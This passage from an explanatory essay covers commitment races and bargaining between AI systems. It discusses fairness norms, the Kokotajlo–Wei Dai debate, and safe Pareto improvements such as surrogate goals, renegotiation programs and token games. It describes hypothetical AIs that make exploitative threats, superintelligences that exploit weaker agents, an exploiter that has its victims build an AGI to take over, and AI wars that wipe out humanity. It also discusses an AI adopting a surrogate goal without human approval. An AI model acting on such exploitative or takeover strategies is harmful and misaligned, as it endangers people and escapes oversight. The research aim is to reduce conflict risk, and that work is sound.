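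The victims would first have to overcome a free-rider problem, because each would rather leave the burden to the other 19. They would also have to agree on who the exploiter was. A commenter on Kokotajlo's original post had in mind several groups that ended up punishing one another endlessly because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. These people were trying to be rational, and some had drawn on theories about how ideal agents should behave. If they had been able to call on allies, their disputes might just have grown.

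A coalition strong enough to stop a bully can also make unfair demands of outsiders or of its own weaker members. The prospect of retaliation then discourages individuals from exploiting others but makes it safer for the coalition to do so.

Kokotajlo suggests learning from history which ideas of fairness have worked. This could help with the problem of agreement, since an AI system would not have to invent a standard from nothing. He also mentions cultures in which people could swear oaths and would lose a great deal of status if they broke them.

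The historical record may be less helpful than this suggests. It is easier to learn which norms survived than why, and a norm may have survived because it benefited a powerful group. In Huck and Oechssler's large groups, fair and unfair customs can both persist for a long time. An oath also relies on neighbours who will notice when somebody breaks it and think less of them, so it is not much use between strangers who bargain once for very high stakes.

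### Agents with little to lose

An exploitative commitment is a gamble on the other side's willingness to yield, and the gamble looks worse the more an agent would suffer in a conflict. Suppose an agent can either take 5 units for certain or commit to demanding 8. If a conflict would give it *c* units, which may be a negative number, the commitment is better when the other side's probability of yielding exceeds

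> (5 − *c*)/(8 − *c*)

| What the agent would get from a conflict | How likely the other side must be to yield |
|---|---|
| −100 | more than 97% |
| −10 | more than 83% |
| 0 | more than 62.5% |
| 3 | more than 40% |

DiGiovanni thinks an agent probably needs values that are extreme by human standards, and little to lose, before it will commit to hurting others if they refuse its demands, even though hurting them wouldn't benefit it. Most humans want to stay alive and keep what they have. If most AI systems also care about things that a war would destroy, few of them will find such a commitment worth the risk.

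He is unsure how far this extends beyond humans. He argues that evolution tends to favour an intrinsic preference for symmetric ideas of fairness, but that the range of possible minds is large and nobody knows what misaligned AI systems might prefer. A system that cared only about a distant goal might regard the destruction of a planet as a minor setback. The table also shows that even an agent without unusual values will make the commitment if it is confident enough that the other side will yield. An agent that would lose 10 units in a conflict will still commit if it is 90% sure of this.

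Having little to lose also helps an agent hold out once a dispute has begun. A fair agent that cares more about avoiding war is more tempted to give in, as in the population example when conflict became more damaging. The agents least likely to start such disputes may therefore also be the easiest to exploit.

### Would AI systems inherit human weaknesses?

Kokotajlo expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these problems better than humans do, and he thinks humans handle them fairly well compared with naive consequentialists. He expects AGIs to build a society at least as good at coordinating diverse agents as dath ilan, the cooperative utopia in Yudkowsky's fiction.

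Wei Dai questioned both halves of this. He argued that humans are rather bad at resisting threats. Many people change their behaviour because of threats of hell, which he regards as bluffs. Heroes in popular films give in to threats, and governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. He also pointed to Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller, visible sum behind. Most philosophers apparently think the player should take both, because the prediction has already been made. An agent who reasons this way may give in to threats because it thinks it can no longer affect what the threatener expects.

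The experiments on unfair offers seem to show greater resistance, but refusing in a laboratory usually costs only a few euros. Akdeniz and van Veelen left the largest stakes out of their main comparison because researchers disagree about whether the size of the stakes matters. Refusing an unfair offer when little is at stake is good evidence of a sense of fairness, but weaker evidence that someone would refuse when a life was at risk. Wei Dai's examples are anecdotes, but several involve stakes that high.

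Newcomb's problem is a less reliable guide. DiGiovanni points out that someone who would take both boxes can still commit in advance to resisting exploitation, because the commitment causes others to treat them better. A person's view about an unexpected prediction may therefore be weak evidence of how they would prepare for a threat they can foresee.

Wei Dai's larger worry is that AI systems that learn from humans or defer to them will be only about as good as humans at handling threats. He imagines a top tier of superintelligences, built by especially wise or lucky civilisations, that cooperate with one another and exploit everyone else they can. Many future threats will also be unlike anything in human evolution or history, so people may handle them even worse than they handle present ones. That would undermine the hope that tested norms and inherited emotions will protect an agent.

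He saw two possible improvements. AI systems could learn from people with better intuitions about such problems, who he thinks are more common among AI safety researchers. Or researchers could solve metaphilosophy, the question of how to make progress in philosophy, so that AI systems could improve on human reasoning. But he thought metaphilosophy was less likely to have a neat solution if decision theory does not have one.

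Kokotajlo agreed that humans are pretty bad at this, but observed that society mostly functions. Even if AGIs were only as competent as humans, he would expect them to talk things over, get into a few fights, create and enforce norms, and eventually form a stable government. He accepted that an AGI that defers to humans will be limited by the abilities of the humans it defers to, though one that only learns from them could in principle surpass them.

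He has also suggested that human judgement may compare better with formal theories than it seems to. There may be no simple decision procedure that does well among many different agents who can study one another and rewrite themselves. The best tenth of humans, or perhaps even the best nine tenths, might outperform any procedure of the usual kind. On this view, an AI system that picks up human habits inherits some human weaknesses, but it may still be safer than one that consistently applies a textbook theory.

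Kokotajlo compared the top tier to an elite that rules over everyone else. He thinks this already happens to some extent and is typically not that bad. Wei Dai answered that practical limits restrain today's elites. They have to keep people alive to work, can't make them so unhappy that they rebel, and must spend resources watching for rebellions and suppressing them. A superintelligent exploiter could avoid these limits by demanding that its victims build an AGI that serves the exploiter, and then let that AGI take over. Kokotajlo acknowledged many such differences and was keen to study them, but he did not argue that this one was unimportant.

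They disagree less than it first appears. If AGI does lead to really nasty conflict, Kokotajlo assigns a good part of the probability, possibly most of it, to cases where AGIs deferred to humans. He assigns another large part, possibly larger, to cases where humans knowingly or unknowingly built naive consequentialists. He therefore sees human weakness as one of the main dangers, though he expects things to go well overall.

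### Why the race could continue anyway

Kokotajlo suspects that symmetry-breakers favour fairness and cooperation over risky brinkmanship. He is far from confident that their combined effect is strong enough to solve the problem, and says he would no longer prioritise it if he were. DiGiovanni is sceptical for much the same reason. Neither has tried to measure the effect, which would require knowing what kinds of agents will exist and what they will believe about one another.

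Even a strong preference for fairness would not end the race, because an agent that commits to 5 units has the same reason to hurry as one that commits to 8. Haste also weakens the symmetry-breakers, because refusers, coalitions and the cost of conflict can influence an agent's demand only if it thinks about them first. Fair agents who commit early may also choose different standards of fairness.

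Rare conflicts can also matter a lot if they are severe enough. If one encounter in a hundred ends in a conflict in which each party loses 1,000 units, each loses an average of 10 units per encounter, as much as the whole amount they had to divide. If only one encounter in a thousand ended this way, the average loss would still be 1 unit each. Kokotajlo thinks a stable society is by far the most likely result if AGIs as competent as humans take over, but he still calls the risk unacceptably high.

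## Can a clash between committed agents be made less costly?

Cutting the damage from each conflict to a hundredth reduces the average loss as much as making conflicts a hundred times rarer. DiGiovanni would therefore add a failsafe to any bargaining rule, including the Fair Policy, to limit the damage when the two sides' demands are incompatible. The bargaining rule sets what an agent demands, so it prevents conflict only if the other side's demand turns out to be compatible.

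### A cheaper fight with the same demands

The failsafe he has in mind is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni describes a clash that such a change could make less harmful, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's. Each may also refuse to make its demand conditional on the other's, since that would weaken its bargaining position.

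Suppose two AIs are bargaining over 10 units of a resource, and a fight would leave each with −10. They could agree beforehand to simulate the fight if their demands clash, and to honour the result. If each has an even chance of winning all 10 units, each expects 5.

| | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist on 6 | −10, −10 | 5, 5 |
| One insists on 6 and the other yields | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |

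Neither AI does worse in either row, but the agreement could change how often each row occurs. Without it, yielding is worth 4 and fighting −10, so an AI that expects its opponent to insist should yield. The agreement raises the value of fighting to 5, so neither AI has a reason to yield. Suppose A is 95% sure that B would have yielded without the agreement. A then expects 5.2 units from insisting on 6. If they make the agreement and B is still as likely to yield, A expects 5.95. If B stops yielding, A expects only 5, so it would prefer not to make the agreement. Clippy opted out of the step-down procedure for a similar reason.

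The improvement is therefore safe only if the parties bargain as if a fight were still as harmful as before. Researchers have proposed several ways to arrange this.

### Surrogate goals

One way to limit the damage from a clash is to redirect threats towards something the target did not originally care about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

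Suppose A demands 3 units from B and threatens to destroy B's factory otherwise. Carrying out the threat would cost A 2 units and B 20, and B gives in 70% of the time. B now builds a successor that also hates the idea of a rocket hitting a certain empty patch of desert. The successor is as likely to give in to a threat against the desert as to one against the factory. If firing the rocket costs A only 1.9 units, A does slightly better by threatening the desert:

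> threatening the factory: 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5
>
> threatening the desert: 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1.9 = 1.53

B's expected loss, measured by its original goals, falls from 8.1 units to 2.1 because it no longer risks losing the factory. A has almost no reason to change its demand.

B does not have to change its values to achieve this. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, it is enough for B to give in to surrogate threats as often as it would to equally credible real ones. A also has to believe that B will give in, or A will keep threatening the factory. B can compensate A for the risk that it won't by responding to surrogate threats that are noticeably easier to carry out.

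A surrogate goal doesn't prevent exploitation, since B hands over 3 units as often as before. But it could work well alongside a rule against giving in. If B always refuses, an opponent that is committed to carrying out its threat will hit the desert, and B will lose nothing it originally cared about. This only works if the opponent learns about the surrogate goal before it commits to attacking the factory.

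Oesterheld has also pointed out that the argument for surrogate goals only compares having one with what the agent would otherwise have done, and some third strategy might be better than both. For example, B might do better to refuse more often instead of giving in to a harmless threat 70% of the time.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a more general version, in which people send representatives to play a game for them. The people can jointly instruct their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently from the people they represent. Each side needs to know that the other's representative follows these instructions, which may be hard to verify when a human makes the decisions.

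### Programs that renegotiate

Computer programs may be easier to inspect. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing an action. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 reverses these values, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. This can happen if each person expects the other to give way and submits a program that always picks their own favourite slot.

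A renegotiation program keeps the player's original program as its default. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate, and runs the default if the other can't. If both can, each program works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they stick with the defaults. Here they could both propose slot 3. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, A demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation they make the same demands, and after the clash each still attempts to take over, but B doesn't trigger the device.

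DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player never expects to do worse by using a renegotiation program if they are certain that the other player won't punish them for it. But the players still have to propose the same improvement. If one insists on moving to slot 1 and the other on moving to slot 2, their original clash remains.

In the proposed solution, each program announces a set of acceptable improvements. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The first player can accept slot 1 and also offer slot 3 as a fallback. Slot 3 gives the second player 1 unit, the same as conceding slot 1 would, so offering it gives them no reason to hold out, whereas also offering slot 2 would. The first player's set should also depend on the other program, because a fallback that saves a deal with one opponent could, against another, lead the rule to pick it over an outcome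 better for the first player.

The main theorem extends this reasoning to other games. It uses each player's lowest efficient payoff, which is the least they get in any outcome on the Pareto boundary. Under the theorem's assumptions, a player whose program might leave them with less than this can switch to a program that they expect to do at least as well. If all players switch, each gets at least their lowest efficient payoff. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each person.

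The guarantee is often modest. In the division of 10 units, giving everything to one party is efficient, so each party is guaranteed only 0. That is much better than a fight worth −10, but no better than a failed negotiation that leaves both parties with nothing. No stronger guarantee is possible in general, because when the players' interests partly conflict, there are always some beliefs under which rational players do no better than this minimum.

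The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The players submit their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. A player choosing between two programs with the same expected payoff picks the one that accepts more outcomes. Each player must also be certain that offering a fallback won't make the other bargain harder.

DiGiovanni has since discussed two objections to this last assumption. First, agents might base their demands on crude information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent that doesn't use them could demand more from those that do. Second, the published algorithm offers its fallback even to programs that renegotiate more aggressively because of it, so those programs risk little by being aggressive. Making the fallback conditional seems to fix this, but the fix still needs to be checked formally.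 He also reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument did not seem to require simultaneous commitments, though this also needs checking.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify by watching how the parties behave, without inspecting code or reading minds. Courts or concern for reputation could therefore enforce these commitments.

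In their main example, two countries both claim part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If both send their navies, they go to war. Each country may expect to be the only one to send its navy, which would be worth 5 to it. No outcome is worth more than 7 in total, so they can't settle on one that gives both what they expect.

They can instead play what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. The countries first commit to a lottery over real outcomes for each possible result of the game. Each country then writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. If A writes "navy" and B writes "announcement", for instance, A has a two-thirds chance of controlling the whole seaway and B has a one-third chance. The country that gets control receives a payoff of 8 and the other receives −1, so A's expected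 payoff is 5 and B's is 2.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| A sends its navy, B announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| A announces, B sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but this formula gives −4.) This leaves both countries at least as well off in every row and doesn't change their bargaining incentives. In either game, A should choose the navy only if it thinks B is more than 77% likely to announce. The simulated war changed these incentives because it improved only the outcome of a clash. The token game improves the other outcomes too, so it makes war less harmful without making either country more willing to risk it.

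This assumes that the countries will play two games with the same structure in the same way. The peaceful outcomes must also leave room for improvement. In the division of 10 units, a split of 6 and 4 already uses all 10, so the only formula of this kind that makes nobody worse off leaves every payoff unchanged, including the payoffs from a fight. This sort of token game therefore can't help the two AIs that each demand 60%.

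Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider a more powerful arrangement, in which the parties can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and jointly commit to an outcome based on that. A safe Pareto improvement then exists whenever some outcome is still wasteful after they rule out strictly inferior actions. This would cover the clash at 60%, but each AI would have to prove what it would otherwise have demanded.

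They also show that if token games can use lotteries, a computer can efficiently determine whether a suitable token game exists. The parties might instead disarm by promising not to take certain actions. Deciding whether any such promise would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

### Higher demands and lost options

Even a well-designed failsafe can lead agents to demand more if they know about it when they choose their demands. DiGiovanni compares this with moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Participation independence does not fully prevent this, because an agent can satisfy that condition by raising its demands on all counterparts, including those without a failsafe.

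A stricter requirement, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence, would prevent this. The agent must make the same demand as if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part. He has not settled whether this is necessary, but it could matter a lot for surrogate goals. An agent that chooses its demands before adopting a surrogate goal knows that any threats will be aimed at something it doesn't yet care about, so it is free to be greedy. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, the threats will matter to it when it chooses its demands. The surrogate goal should therefore come first, but agents in a commitment race have an incentive to fix their demands as early as possible.

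Early decisions could also rule out a failsafe altogether. As a precaution, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception that lets the AI adopt one if it can't consult any humans.

His agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, aims to reduce such risks. It includes testing whether current AI models recommend commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, or make clear mistakes in reasoning about them. The tests focus on narrow failures because broader changes to how models bargain could have bad side effects, such as delaying useful commitments. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, gives more detail on the workflow and on which failures he considers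 unambiguously bad.

Little evidence so far shows how serious the problem is. DiGiovanni says current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about these ideas, but he calls this anecdotal. He expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it's uncertain whether results from current models will apply to later ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first evaluations but gives no failure rates. It also describes work on a benchmark for how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements. Very few people were working on the agenda, so the Center planned a four-week online course in August to train more.

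DiGiovanni thinks capable AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without this help, since a less damaging conflict benefits everyone. But he worries that early AIs or their developers may rule out the option before anyone has thought carefully about it.

### Delaying commitments

If haste is the problem, it might help to delay when commitments become binding. Under the Boomerang protocol, everyone registers commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Normally, only the party that registered second can make its decision depend on the other's.

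Suppose A registers a demand for 8 of 10 units at noon, and B registers the same demand a minute later without seeing A's. B can submit a sealed decision to withdraw if A does not. A keeps its demand, so B's commitment lapses and B takes 2 units. They also have time before the deadline to look for a deal they both prefer. An extra rule lets A promise to withdraw if B follows through on such a deal.

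The protocol avoids a fight in this case but gives A 8 units for being a minute faster. If B has a rule against giving in, B will keep its demand and the parties will fight anyway. The protocol also works only if parties can't easily make binding commitments elsewhere. An AI that can rewrite its own code might not need the shared system, and other parties could pay a trusted intermediary to make an early decision credible.

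### Refusing to look

An agent can avoid pressure from another party's commitment by not learning about it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes that each side commit before it simulates the other. If their demands overlap, each limits the damage by destroying part of what the other takes. In the post's example, both parties demand 51% of a pie. Each reduces the other's share to 49%, then removes a further half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%, so both end up with 47%.

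The losses grow quickly with larger overlaps. Under the same rule, if both demand *d* per cent, each ends up with

> 200 − 3*d*

per cent, as long as this is not negative. Two parties that demand 60% therefore get only 20% each and destroy the other 60% of the pie. Above two thirds, both get nothing. The proposal depends on the parties guessing each other's demands fairly accurately without looking, and its author expects superintelligences to do this well.

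The flaw the author later found concerns opponents that have already made themselves completely unyielding. An agent could make an exception and yield, but only to opponents that became unyielding before they could know about the exception. It would then avoid some fights without giving anyone who knows about the exception a reason to become unyielding. But if many agents make the exception, those that commit themselves without knowing about it will do well, and the race may start again.

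One commenter replied that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding. If unfair agents often used this trick, others would become suspicious of all unyielding opponents and refuse them too. The author thought this might be right, but only if the opponent's earlier decision somehow depended on how others would respond. An agent may also find it hard to think about its situation without accidentally predicting what the other party will do.

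### Leaving the choice to a wiser successor

Leaving the choice of strategy to a wiser successor, as Kokotajlo suggests, would help with commitments that an agent makes because it doesn't yet know enough. The two AGIs that went to war over different definitions of fairness, for example, might have recognised the danger if they had waited. A successor might also discover a new safe Pareto improvement.

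Waiting is risky because other agents may commit in the meantime. A successor that chooses by expected consequences will then give in to whatever commitments it finds. It could instead ignore what it has learned, but two agents that are "updateless" in this way can still end up in Chicken. DiGiovanni cites work suggesting that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves, so even a successor that is wiser in general might inherit its predecessor's mistakes about when to commit.

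An agent that leaves everything to its successor may even lose the chance to use a safe Pareto improvement as a failsafe, if these turn out to be harder to arrange after one side has committed. As a compromise, the agent could adopt the surrogate goal now and let a successor that already has this goal decide what to demand. The successor could then take its time, although an opponent might still commit to a high demand in the meantime.
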